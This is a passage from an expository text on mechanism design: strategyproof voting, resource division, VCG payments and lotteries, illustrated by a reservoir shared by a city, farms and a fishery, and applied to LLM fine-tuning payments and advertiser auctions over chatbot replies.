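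The theorem doesn't apply if the operator knows that preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a stakeholder wants on one issue doesn't depend on what is decided on the others. The operator can then hold a separate vote on each project. If the City likes the pipeline, adding it improves any package for the City, so the City should vote for it without guessing the other results.

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) generalizes this method. Each project has its own list of winning coalitions, and the operator builds the project if its supporters form one of them. Adding a supporter can never turn a winning coalition into a losing one. The pipeline might need any two supporters, while the fish ladder might need the Fishery and one other. The paper proves that, when preferences are separable, these are the only strategyproof rules that leave every package possible.

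Such rules can still choose one package when everyone would prefer another. Suppose three projects each benefit a different stakeholder, giving that stakeholder 5 points and taking 2 from each of the others. Each project gets one vote out of three, so under majority voting the operator builds nothing and everyone gets 0. If it built all three, each stakeholder would gain 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. Requiring only one supporter per project would fix this case. But if each project gave its beneficiary only 3 points, the operator would still build all three under that rule, and everyone would lose a point.

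The stakeholders could all benefit by agreeing to support each other's projects, so coalitions can manipulate issue-by-issue voting, unlike the median rule for choosing a single level. However, no stakeholder has an incentive to keep the agreement, because each does at least as well by voting against the projects it dislikes.

A similar result holds when the issues are levels, such as the sizes of a spring release and a summer release. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1983) shows that if stakeholders have separable preferences with a single ideal point, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimity depends only on those ideal points and splits into a separate rule for each level. For example, the operator could set each release at the median of the stakeholders' ideal sizes for it.

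Water that leaves in spring isn't there in summer, so preferences over the two levels may not be separable. Suppose the Farms' ideal is 40 in each season, but they care mostly that the two releases add up to 80. The City wants 20 in spring and 10 in summer, and the Fishery wants 70 in spring and 20 in summer. With honest reports, the medians are 40 and 20, which add up to only 60. The Farms can't raise the summer median, but by reporting 60 for spring they get 60 and 20. Border and Jordan find that without separability, strategyproofness leads to dictatorship, even if the operator knows that everyone's preferences are quadratic.

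Honest voting may not have a clear meaning in such cases. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* (2010) points out that voters may feel uncomfortable stating a preference on one issue without knowing the outcome of the others. The same difficulty arises when people rate a language model's answers, since, as *Aggregation* notes, a more helpful answer may carry more risk. The operator can sometimes help by redefining the issues. For example, the Farms might have separable preferences over the total release and the fraction released in spring, but the City and the Fishery would need to have them too.

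Because a joint budget rules out some packages, a stakeholder can gain by withholding its vote from a project it likes, even when preferences are separable. Suppose the City likes all three projects and values the pipeline at 5, the lining at 3 and the ladder at 1. The Farms support the pipeline and the lining, and the Fishery supports the lining and the ladder. The operator can afford only two projects, so it builds the two with the most votes and breaks ties in favour of the ladder. If the City votes for all three, the lining gets three votes and the others get two each, so the operator builds the lining and the ladder, which are worth 4 to the City. If the City withholds its vote from the ladder, the operator builds the lining and the pipeline, which are worth 8 to the City.

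Massó and Barberà's *Voting by Committees under Constraints* characterizes the strategyproof rules that remain when some packages aren't feasible. A tight budget can make the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply in full again. If the operator can afford only one of the three projects, it has four options, including building nothing, and separable preferences allow a stakeholder to rank them in any order. The operator could reserve some money for the lining and hold a separate vote on whether to spend the rest on the pipeline or the ladder. Each vote would then have only two possible results, but the operator could no longer build both the pipeline and the ladder.

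Dividing a fixed amount of water among seasons causes a similar problem. Suppose the operator has 100 units to spread over spring, summer and autumn. The City wants 10, 20 and 70, the Farms want 20, 70 and 10, and the Fishery wants 70, 10 and 20. The median for each season is 20, which leaves 40 units unassigned. If the operator scales the medians up to total 100, each season gets 33.3. The Fishery can then gain by misreporting its ideal as 80, 10 and 10, which lowers the autumn median to 10 and changes the result to 40, 40 and 20. The total distance between the result and the Fishery's true ideal falls from 73.3 to 60.

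### Dividing a resource into shares

When the operator gives each stakeholder its own share, the shares must add up to the amount available. Suppose there are 90 units of water, and the City wants 20, the Farms 40 and the Fishery 60, for a total of 120. Each stakeholder cares only about its own share, and its preferences over that share are single-peaked because too much water can be as unwelcome as too little.

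Proportional division gives everyone 75% of what they claim, so the City gets 15, the Farms 30 and the Fishery 45. If the Farms claim 60 instead of 40, the claims add up to 140 and the Farms get 60 × 90/140, or about 38.6.

The *uniform rule* gives everyone the amount they claim, up to a common cap. The operator can find the cap by starting with equal shares of 30. The City wants only 20 units, so the operator splits its remaining 10 equally between the Farms and the Fishery, which makes the shares 20, 35 and 35. A stakeholder i with ideal xᵢ receives min(xᵢ, λ), where λ is the cap that makes the shares add up to 90. When the stakeholders want less in total than the operator has to distribute, the rule uses a common minimum instead. If their ideals were 10, 20 and 40, and the operator had to distribute all 90 units, the shares would be 25, 25 and 40.

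The Farms can't gain by misreporting under this rule. They already get less than they want, and any claim above 35 still gets them 35, while any claim below 35 gets them even less. The City gets its ideal share, so it has no reason to misreport.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is strategyproof, efficient and anonymous. Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than their ideal when water is short, or less than their ideal when there is too much of it. Anonymity can be replaced by the requirement that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. The theorem needs all three conditions:

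- *Equal division* gives everyone 30. It is strategyproof and anonymous, but inefficient, because the City gets 10 units it doesn't want while the others are short.
- *Proportional division* is efficient and anonymous, but the Farms can manipulate it.
- *A queue* serves the stakeholders in a fixed order until the water runs out. With the City first and the Fishery last, they get 20, 40 and 30. This is efficient and strategyproof, but it isn't anonymous.

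The proof has a lot in common with Moulin's result. Sprumont shows that under an efficient, strategyproof rule, each stakeholder's share is the median of its ideal, a floor and a ceiling, where the floor and ceiling depend only on what the others report. Anonymity makes these bounds the same function for everyone, and the fixed total determines them. With 90 units, if all three stakeholders claim 90, each gets 30, so 30 is the ceiling for anyone whose two rivals claim 90. If the City then lowers its claim to 20, which is below that ceiling, it gets 20. The other two have identical claims, so they get 35 each, and 35 is therefore the ceiling for anyone whose rivals claim 90 and 20. Repeating this argument for the other possible claims leaves only the uniform rule.

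The rule doesn't require preferences to be exactly single-peaked. *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem* (Massó and Neme) identifies the largest set of preferences, including all single-peaked ones, for which some rule is strategyproof, efficient and meets a strong symmetry condition.

An operator should still be careful about who counts as a claimant. If the Farms registered as two users who each wanted 20 units, the cap would fall to 30. The Farms would get 40 units in total instead of 35, and the Fishery would get 30. The rule also does not account for how badly each stakeholder needs the next unit. And if the operator divides the water again every month, stakeholders may make claims with later months in mind.

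### Dividing several goods

A good rule is much harder to find when the operator divides two goods that stakeholders are willing to trade off. Suppose the City and the Farms share 60 units of spring water and 60 of summer water, and both always want more of each. A share of s units of spring water and m of summer water is worth s^(2/3) × m^(1/3) to the City and s^(1/3) × m^(2/3) to the Farms. If the operator maximizes the Nash product, with getting nothing as the fallback, the City gets 40 units of spring water and 20 of summer water. The Farms get 20 and 40, which is worth about 31.7 to them.

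If the Farms pretend to value the two kinds of water equally, they get 25.7 units of spring water and 36 of summer water. They give up 4 units of summer water, which they value more, for 5.7 units of spring water, and the bundle is worth about 32.2 to them. They still receive most of the summer water after understating their interest in it, because the City cares less about it.

A division that maximizes this product is also called proportionally fair. In *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) note that no truthful mechanism can implement it without money, and they design truthful mechanisms that approximate it.

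The same problem arises with other aims. Sprumont traces impossibility results for exchange economies to Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 work. In 1991 Lin Zhou proved that if two people divide two or more goods and may have any of the standard preferences for more of each, an efficient and strategyproof rule must be dictatorial. The dictator always wants more, so the other person gets nothing. Shigehiro Serizawa later proved that for any number of people who each start with some of the goods, no efficient and strategyproof rule always leaves everyone at least as well off as they started. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel report in *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money* that when two people divide several goods, no dictatorial mechanism can guarantee more than half of the best possible result on a suitable measure of welfare.

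A strategyproof rule becomes possible again if each stakeholder needs the goods in fixed proportions. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed *dominant resource fairness* in 2011 for computer clusters, where each job needs certain amounts of processor time and memory. A user's *dominant resource* is the one they need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives all users an equal share of their dominant resources and makes that share as large as the supplies allow.

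Suppose the operator has 120 units of water and 120 hours of pumping. Each batch for the City takes 1 unit of water and 2 hours of pumping, and each batch for the Farms takes 4 units and 1 hour. Pumping is the City's dominant resource and water is the Farms'. If the City gets 40 batches and the Farms get 20, the City uses 80 hours of pumping and the Farms use 80 units of water, each two-thirds of the supply. Together they use all the water, so neither can get more batches without taking water from the other. An equal split of both resources would produce only 30 batches for the City and 15 for the Farms.

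If the City claims to need 2 units of water per batch, the operator gives it 60 units of water and 60 hours of pumping, which is enough for 30 real batches. If it claims to need 3 hours of pumping per batch, it gets 30 units of water and 90 hours of pumping, which is also enough for 30. In both cases, exaggerating gets the City more of the resource it exaggerated but less of the one that limits its output. This protection against exaggeration disappears if the City can substitute one resource for the other, for instance by using less pumping when it has more water.

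### Checking that the structure holds

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about preferences, so the operator needs evidence that those assumptions hold. Suppose the Fishery likes a release of 70 best, but prefers a very small release to a middling one because a middling release draws fish upstream and then strands them. Its preferences then have two peaks. The median is 30 when everyone reports honestly, but the Fishery can lower it to 20, which it prefers, by reporting 0.

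The uniform rule can fail in a similar way if stakeholders care about each other's shares. Suppose the Fishery's ideal is 30 units instead of 60. The claims of 20, 40 and 30 then add up to exactly 90, and everyone gets their ideal. But if runoff from the Farms harms the fish, the Fishery may prefer to claim 60. It then gets 35 units, 5 more than it can use, and the Farms get 35 instead of 40.

To test for single-peakedness, the operator can ask each stakeholder to compare levels on the same side of its ideal. A Fishery with an ideal of 70 should prefer 50 to 30, and 30 to 10. The Fishery has no direct reason to lie as long as its answers don't affect the result, but it might lie if it expected the operator to change the rule in response. Past decisions and biological studies provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the stakeholders report.

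The original choice between hold, steady release and flood pulse fails this test. The natural order of these plans is by peak flow, from hold to steady release to flood pulse. The Fishery ranks the flood pulse first, so the test requires it to prefer the steady release to hold, but it ranks the steady release last.

No other order works for the reservoir example either, because every plan is somebody's last choice. The middle plan is never last in a single-peaked ranking of three plans, since it is either the favourite or between the favourite and the plan at the other end. Rankings of three plans are therefore single-peaked in a common order exactly when at least one plan is nobody's last choice.

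Of the 216 possible profiles of three stakeholders, 168 pass this test for some order. But the operator has to fix the order before collecting the rankings, for reasons that don't depend on them. If the operator instead looks for an order that fits the submitted rankings and then takes the median, stakeholders who may submit any ranking can influence which order is used, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the whole procedure.

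The operator could instead keep the question narrow enough for the structure to hold, as it does when it settles on a spring release and asks only about its size. But then the operator has decided the timing itself, and the Farms and the Fishery may disagree most about timing.

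## Charging and paying stakeholders

No single-peaked order fits hold, steady release and flood pulse, but the operator may be able to get honest answers about them by charging for influence. Suppose the scores in the original table are amounts of money, in thousands of dollars. The City would then pay up to 4 to have hold instead of the steady release, and up to 10 to have it instead of the flood pulse. If the operator carries out plan x and charges stakeholder i a payment pᵢ, the stakeholder ends up with

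vᵢ(x) − pᵢ,

where vᵢ(x) is its value for the plan. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*. They imply that a stakeholder's value for a plan doesn't depend on how much money it has left.

An outcome now consists of a plan and a set of payments. Everyone would rather pay less, so some rankings of these outcomes are impossible. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that stakeholders could rank the outcomes in any order.

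Allowing payments also narrows the choice of aim. Hold, for instance, is no longer Pareto-efficient, because the Farms could compensate the others for switching to the steady release. Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, note that with quasi-linear preferences, an efficient rule has to give everybody's values equal weight. An operator that wants efficiency therefore has to choose the plan with the highest total value in money.

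### Paying for the effect on others

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally believed that nobody could provide public goods at an efficient level, because people would hide what they were willing to pay. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) showed that suitable charges solve this problem when preferences are quasi-linear. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961, so the method is called the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*.

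The operator collects a reported value rᵢ(x) from each stakeholder for each plan and chooses the plan x* with the highest total. Each stakeholder then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

pᵢ = (the others' highest possible total) − (the others' total under x*).

Both totals use every report except stakeholder i's. If everyone reports honestly, the operator chooses the steady release, and the payments are as follows.

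| | Others' best total | Others' total under steady release | Payment | Own value | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 15 (flood pulse) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Farms | 14 (hold) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Fishery | 16 (steady release) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Fishery pays nothing because the operator would have chosen the steady release without it. It could still change the plan to hold by falsely reporting a value of 10, but it would now have to pay 6 for a plan worth 4 to it, because the City and the Farms together value the steady release at 16 and hold at 10.

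To see why honesty is always a dominant strategy, substitute the payment into stakeholder i's utility. If the operator chooses x, the stakeholder ends up with

vᵢ(x) + (the others' reported total under x) − (the others' highest possible total).

The last term doesn't depend on what the stakeholder reports, so the stakeholder wants the operator to choose the plan that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. The operator maximizes rᵢ(x) plus the others' reported total, which equals that sum if the stakeholder reports its true values. A false report therefore can't leave the stakeholder better off. This is true even if the others are lying.

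The payments, like the choice of plan, don't depend on where each stakeholder sets its zero point. But the scores can no longer be capped at 10, because a stakeholder may be willing to pay more than that for a plan.

A sealed-bid auction for one item is a special case. *Aggregation* gives an example with bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1. The bidder who offered 6 wins and pays 4, the item's value to the next-highest bidder.

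### The money left over

The operator has collected 13. If it splits the money equally, each stakeholder gets back about 4.33, but then everyone has an interest in raising the others' payments. The Fishery can gain by reporting 5 for hold instead of its true value of 4. The steady release still wins, by 16 to 15, but the Farms' payment rises from 8 to 9. The operator now has 14 to return, so the Fishery gets back about 4.67.

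A refund does no harm if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Any mechanism that adds such refunds or fees to the VCG payments is called a *Groves scheme*. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if people may have any values, these are the only mechanisms with dominant strategies and Pareto-optimal decisions. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to many restricted sets of values, including all convex sets, which contain every weighted average of any two of their members. Knowing more about the stakeholders therefore may not give the operator other options.

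As Baliga and Maskin report, Green and Laffont later showed that no Groves scheme always balances the budget. A small example shows the difficulty. The City and the Farms each gain or lose 1 if the operator repairs a canal, and nothing happens to either if it doesn't. Under a Groves scheme, the City ends up with the total value of the decision minus an amount h that depends only on the Farms' report, and the Farms end up with the total minus an amount k that depends only on the City's. If the payments balance, the two stakeholders together end up with exactly the total, so

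total value = h(Farms' report) + k(City's report).

In the two cases where the stakeholders agree, the total value is 2 if both gain and 0 if both would lose, because the operator then leaves the canal alone. These add up to 2. The total value is 0 in both cases where they disagree, so that sum is 0. But each pair of cases contains every value of h and k exactly once, so the two sums should be equal.

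The operator could give the surplus to someone with no influence over the decision. The plan would then be efficient, but the stakeholders would have only 3 left between them, compared with at least 14 under any of the three plans without charges. If the operator keeps the money, it has a reason to cheat, because it could collect an extra 1 by secretly changing the Fishery's report for hold from 4 to 5.

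The operator can also run short when the plan itself costs money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a simple version in which the operator carries out a project if its total reported value exceeds its cost, and each person pays the cost minus the others' total value. Suppose a canal lining costs 12 and is worth 6, 5 and 4 to the three stakeholders. They pay 3, 2 and 1, so the operator is 6 short. It could instead charge everyone a fixed share of 4 and apply the VCG payments to their values net of that share. This would always cover the cost, but it might raise too much, and a stakeholder with no use for the lining would still have to pay 4.

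### Collusion and unequal wealth

The proof that stakeholders do best by reporting honestly assumes that each acts alone. If the City and the Farms both report 20 for the steady release, neither pays anything, because either report would be enough to select it without the other. Together they save 13.

Collusion can also change the plan. If the City and the Fishery each report 20 for hold, the operator chooses hold and charges them nothing, although the true total is only 14. These agreements carry some risk. If the City and the Farms have exaggerated but the Fishery unexpectedly reports 30 for the flood pulse, the steady release still wins, by 40 to 35, and the City pays 15 for a plan worth 6 to it.

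One stakeholder can collude with itself if the operator doesn't check identities. For example, the Farms could register as two users who each report 20 for the steady release, and they would get their favourite plan without paying anything.

Even when everyone is honest, willingness to pay is a poor measure of need if some stakeholders are richer than others. Suppose the original scores measure benefit on a common scale, but a dollar matters half as much to the City as to the others. The City is then willing to pay 20 for hold and 12 for the steady release. Total willingness to pay is 24 for hold, 22 for the steady release and 15 for the flood pulse, so the operator holds the water back, and the Farms lose their favourite plan because the City has more money. The City pays 11 and the Fishery pays 2.

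If the operator knew how much a dollar mattered to each stakeholder, it could count the City's reports at half weight and double the City's charge. It would choose the steady release, the City would pay 10, and honesty would remain a dominant strategy. But this requires comparing how much money matters to different people, which measuring everything in money was supposed to avoid. It also doesn't help stakeholders who lack the cash. Farms with only 6 to spend can't pay the 8 they owe for the steady release, however much they need it. An operator that decides repeatedly could instead give everyone an equal budget in an artificial currency.

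### Charging for the average effect

The *expected-externality mechanism* balances the budget exactly. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published it in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow independently developed a similar one. The operator charges stakeholders for their average effect on others, given what everybody believes about the others' values, instead of their actual effect.

Suppose the operator is deciding whether to close a canal for repairs. The City and the Farms each stand to gain 3 or lose 1, with equal probability. Each knows its own value but not the other's. The operator should do the repairs unless both would lose, since a gain of 3 outweighs a loss of 1.

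If the City reports a gain, the repairs will go ahead whether the Farms gain or lose, so their average value to the Farms is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the City reports a loss, the repairs will go ahead only if the Farms gain, so the average value to the Farms is 3/2 = 1.5. The operator credits the City with that average value, 1 or 1.5, and takes the money from the Farms. It calculates the Farms' credit in the same way and takes that money from the City. The credits cancel out if the two reports match. If they differ, the stakeholder that reported a gain pays the other 0.5. The operator neither keeps nor adds any money.

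If the Farms are honest, the City does best by being honest too:

| City's true value | Average result if honest | Average result if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 3 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Loss of 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

With more stakeholders, each receives a credit equal to the average effect of its own report on all the others combined, and pays an equal share of every other stakeholder's credit. The others fund each credit in full, so the payments always add up to zero. Baliga and Maskin prove that honesty is an equilibrium if stakeholders' values are independent. A stakeholder's report affects only the plan and its own credit. On average, its value for the plan plus its credit equals the total value for everyone, and an honest report lets the operator maximize that total.

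This makes the mechanism Bayesian incentive-compatible but not strategyproof. Suppose the City would gain 3 from the repairs and is certain that the Farms will report a gain. The repairs will go ahead whatever the City reports, so it can falsely report a loss and collect 0.5. The City is better off lying whenever it believes there is more than a 5/6 probability that the Farms will report a gain. The operator therefore needs the probabilities to be common knowledge, which is a demanding assumption for stakeholders who have just started using a new reservoir. Baliga and Maskin also note that the mechanism can have other equilibria, so the stakeholders may not settle on the honest one.

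### Whether stakeholders would rather stay out

A City that would lose 1 from the repairs expects to end up 0.25 worse off. It would refuse to take part if refusing would stop the repairs. In this example, the operator could fix the problem by raising the payment from 0.5 to 1. The City would then expect to break even, and neither stakeholder would gain by lying if the other was honest. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that in a large class of models, voluntary participation is incompatible with Pareto efficiency.

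Whether taking part leaves a stakeholder worse off depends on what happens if it stays out. Under VCG, an honest stakeholder never does worse than if the others had chosen without it. The City nets 1 from the steady release after its payment. Without the City, the others would have chosen the flood pulse, which is worth 0 to it. But if the City already had a right to a full reservoir, it would give up something worth 10 to get 1.

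Staying out is especially tempting when outsiders share the benefits. Baliga and Maskin illustrate this with communities that pay to reduce pollution. Suppose a total reduction of r units is worth 2√r to each of three communities, and each unit costs 1. The efficient reduction is 9 units, which leaves each community with 6 − 3 = 3 if they share the cost equally. If one community refuses to join, the other two will reduce pollution by 4 units. The outsider then gets a benefit of 4 and pays nothing, so it does better by refusing. Baliga and Maskin conclude that some authority has to compel participation.

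The problem gets worse as the group grows. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied projects that need everyone's consent. According to the Academy, they found that the probability of funding the project tends to zero as the number of people increases. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that they could all be better off with the project. The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries differed in many other ways.

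### When stakeholders make the offers

So far the operator has set the charges, but in *common agency* several stakeholders try to influence one agent by offering it money. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a version in which stakeholders know one another's values and each announces a *contribution schedule*, a list of what it will pay under each plan. The agent picks the plan that is best for itself, counting the payments, and collects what the stakeholders promised for that plan.

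A contribution schedule is *truthful* if the differences between its offers match the differences in the stakeholder's values, except that no offer falls below zero. A stakeholder that wants to keep a surplus of u therefore offers vᵢ(x) − u for each plan, or nothing if this is negative. The word "truthful" is slightly misleading, because the stakeholder doesn't reveal its full values. If the operator has no preference of its own, the following truthful schedules form a Nash equilibrium in the reservoir example:

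| | Hold | Steady release | Flood pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Farms | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Fishery | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total offered | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The operator is indifferent between the plans and picks the steady release. The City can't save money by offering less, because the operator would then switch to another plan. The payments are the same as under VCG, but the City had to work out its offer of 5 from what the others wanted. Under VCG, it could have reported its values and left the calculation to the operator.

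Bernheim and Whinston show that equilibria of this kind always produce an efficient plan. Other equilibria can be inefficient. Suppose the City offers 10 for hold, the Farms offer 4 for the flood pulse, and the Fishery offers 6 for the flood pulse, with no other offers. The operator picks the flood pulse, and no stakeholder can gain by changing its offers alone. The City and the Farms would both do better if they offered 5 and 6 for the steady release, but neither gains by making its offer alone. Truthful schedules prevent this failure because if the City offers 10 for hold, it must also offer 6 for the steady release.

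Efficiency here includes the agent's own interests. If the steady release cost the operator 3 in extra work, its total value would fall to 13 and the flood pulse would be the efficient choice. The result depends on stakeholders being able to pay what they offer, and it leaves out anyone who can't make an offer. If the Fishery consisted of hundreds of people who couldn't organize a joint bid, the operator would have no financial reason to consider them.

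Taking offers is also strange for an agent with a duty to all three stakeholders, because the operator earns more when they disagree. If they all preferred the same plan, nobody would need to pay for it. To keep its fiduciary role, the operator would at least have to pass the money on, and it would then again have to decide who should receive it.

### Payments for influence over a language model

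A company might adapt one large language model for several groups that want different things from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a provider that charges each group for its influence on the training. A group reports its number of members and a *reward model*, which is a function that scores possible responses. The provider trains the model to maximize

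(the sum of all members' expected rewards) − (a penalty for moving away from the starting model).

Without charges, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that likes some responses more than others, but gives all of them a positive score, can always gain by reporting a lower score for the response it likes least. This makes the trained model less likely to produce that response. The proof assumes that the trained model could still produce any response.

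The provider can restore honesty by charging a version of the VCG payment that includes the penalty in the other groups' total. Each group pays the highest total the others could have reached without it, minus their total under the model the provider actually trains. Reporting both its reward model and its size honestly is then a dominant strategy for each group, and no honest group ends up with negative utility. If the provider measures each score with an error of up to ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model, which is 0.1 for five members and an error of 0.01.

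To calculate these payments exactly, the provider has to retrain the model once without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. It could save money by comparing versions of the model stored during the main run, but those versions depend on what the group reported, so the guarantee of honesty no longer holds exactly. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider might then have to pay a group instead of charging it.

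Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7b, a small language model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In a second test, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. A group could exaggerate its size or report a reward model that was more opposed to the other group's. Either lie got the group a model it liked better, but raised its payment by more than the benefit, so honesty was best in every case. To save computation, the provider chose from a limited set of merged models instead of training a new one each time. The tests check the formula on real model outputs, but because the groups were simulated, they don't show how real groups would behave. The theory also puts every member's rewards on a standard scale and assumes that a point on that scale is worth the same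 amount of money to everyone.

#### Auctions for a single reply

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, a mechanism for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's reply. The platform wants replies that the advertisers value but that don't stray too far from those of its reference model, which gives useful answers. VCG would require finding the best possible way to choose among all replies, which would take too much computation.

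In the reservoir example, an imperfect search can give the City a reason to lie. Suppose the operator only has time to compare the City's reported favourite with the Fishery's. With honest reports, it compares hold with the flood pulse and picks the flood pulse, which is worth nothing to the City. If the City reports 11 for the steady release, that plan gets onto the shortlist and wins. The City pays 5 for a plan worth 6 to it, so it gains by lying. Honesty would still be a dominant strategy if the operator drew up the shortlist without looking at the reports.

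MOSAIC also works with a shortlist. A language model writes several candidate replies, usually after seeing short factual descriptions of the advertisers. Each advertiser then reports a reward for every candidate, and the platform picks one reply at random. A candidate's chance of being picked rises with its total reward and with its probability under the reference model. The platform also corrects for the candidate's probability under the model that generated it. A setting called τ determines how closely the result follows the reference model. As the number of candidates grows, the lottery approaches the one that best serves the platform's aim.

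The payment depends on how far an advertiser shifts the lottery. Suppose there are two candidates, each with a 50% chance if the advertiser doesn't take part, and the advertiser's rewards for them are 2 and 0. With τ = 1, its report raises the first candidate's chance to e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Its expected reward is 1.76, and the payment rule leaves it with

log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) ≈ 1.43,

so it pays about 0.33 on average. Soumalias and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for any set of candidates, even a small one, as long as advertisers care about their average result over the lottery. They also show that no payment rule can guarantee every advertiser a utility of at least zero while keeping both honesty and convergence to the best lottery. An advertiser may dislike all the candidates, and it can't escape the reply by staying out. MOSAIC does guarantee this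 to any advertiser whose reward for every candidate is zero or more.

Soumalias and colleagues tested the mechanism on 50 user questions with 25 random seeds each, for 1,250 runs. Each run had two invented advertisers, simulated by giving Llama-2-7b advertising instructions. They scored the chosen reply by how likely the best lottery was to produce it. By this measure, four candidate replies gave better results when the generating model saw the advertisers' descriptions than 20 did when it didn't. With 20 candidates, the mechanism nearly matched their estimate for the best lottery. Without the descriptions, the candidates rarely mentioned the advertisers, and the auction benefited them little.

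The user doesn't bid in this auction. The platform protects the user's interests only by keeping the reply close to the reference model, and it chooses τ while collecting the advertisers' money. Even if advertisers bid honestly, the platform may still give the user too little weight. Any group that supplies feedback but doesn't pay faces the same problem, so systems that learn from such feedback need other protections against misreporting.

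## Deciding partly by lottery

An operator that can't charge anyone can instead leave part of the decision to chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to a rule that uses stakeholders' reported preferences to set a probability for each plan and then draws a plan using those probabilities.

The simplest such rule is *random dictatorship*. The operator draws one stakeholder by lot and carries out its favourite plan. If each stakeholder is equally likely to be drawn, each of the three reservoir plans has a probability of 1/3. The City expects (10 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5.33, the Farms expect (0 + 10 + 5)/3 = 5 and the Fishery expects (4 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4.67. The expected total is 15, compared with the highest possible total of 16, from the steady release.

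A lottery rule is strategyproof if no false report can raise a stakeholder's expected utility, whatever utilities are consistent with its true ranking. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because the Farms' report affects the outcome only if the operator draws them, and in that case naming any plan but their favourite gets them a plan they like less.

### Why unanimity leaves only random dictatorship

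Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives another strategyproof example. The operator draws two plans at random and holds a majority vote between them. A stakeholder's false ranking can change the result only by swinging that vote toward the plan they like less. But this rule violates unanimity. If everyone ranks the flood pulse first, the operator still has a 1/3 chance of drawing the other two plans. With forty plans, the unanimous favourite would have only a 5% chance of winning.

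Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery over ranked plans is a mixture of two kinds of scheme. In a *unilateral* scheme, only one stakeholder's report counts. A *duple* scheme can choose only between two fixed plans. The operator in effect picks one of these schemes at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it to the reports.

In his proof, Gibbard examines what happens when a stakeholder swaps two neighbouring plans in its ranking. Suppose the Farms swap the flood pulse and hold, their bottom two. This can't change the probability of the steady release, because Farms that cared almost only about that plan would then submit whichever ranking made it more likely. The swap can only move probability between the flood pulse and hold. Gibbard shows that the amount it moves is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the Farms' own ranking and gives rise to the unilateral schemes.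 The other depends only on how each stakeholder orders the two swapped plans and gives rise to the duple schemes.

If we also require unanimity, only random dictatorship remains when there are three or more plans. A mixture that included a duple scheme for hold and the steady release would sometimes pick one of them even if everyone ranked the flood pulse first, so unanimity rules that scheme out. A unilateral scheme that depends only on the City's ranking must pick hold when everyone ranks hold first. The other reports don't affect its choice, so it must pick hold whenever the City ranks hold first. The same is true of the other plans, which makes the City a dictator within that scheme.

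The chances must be fixed in advance, but they don't have to be equal. An operator with a special duty to supply drinking water could give the City a 1/2 chance and the others 1/4 each. The City would then expect 6.5, the Farms 3.75 and the Fishery 4.5. If the rule has to treat all stakeholders alike, the chances must be equal.

Gibbard's theorem assumes rankings without ties. If the stakeholder drawn has two equally good favourites, the operator can draw a second stakeholder to choose between them, and still nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But the result can be inefficient, meaning that another lottery would be better for someone and worse for nobody. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient in this sense.

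### Other ballots and reported utilities

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extends his result to other kinds of ballot the operator might use, covering any procedure that gives each stakeholder finitely many strategies. If every stakeholder has a dominant strategy whatever its utilities, the procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones, at least as long as stakeholders use only strategies from a set that includes a dominant one for every utility scale.

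Asking people for their utilities doesn't help either. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that random dictatorships are still the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) offered a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, but John Hegeman found a gap in it. In their 2008 correction, published under the same title, they could close the gap only by adding assumptions. The correction doesn't affect Hylland's proof.

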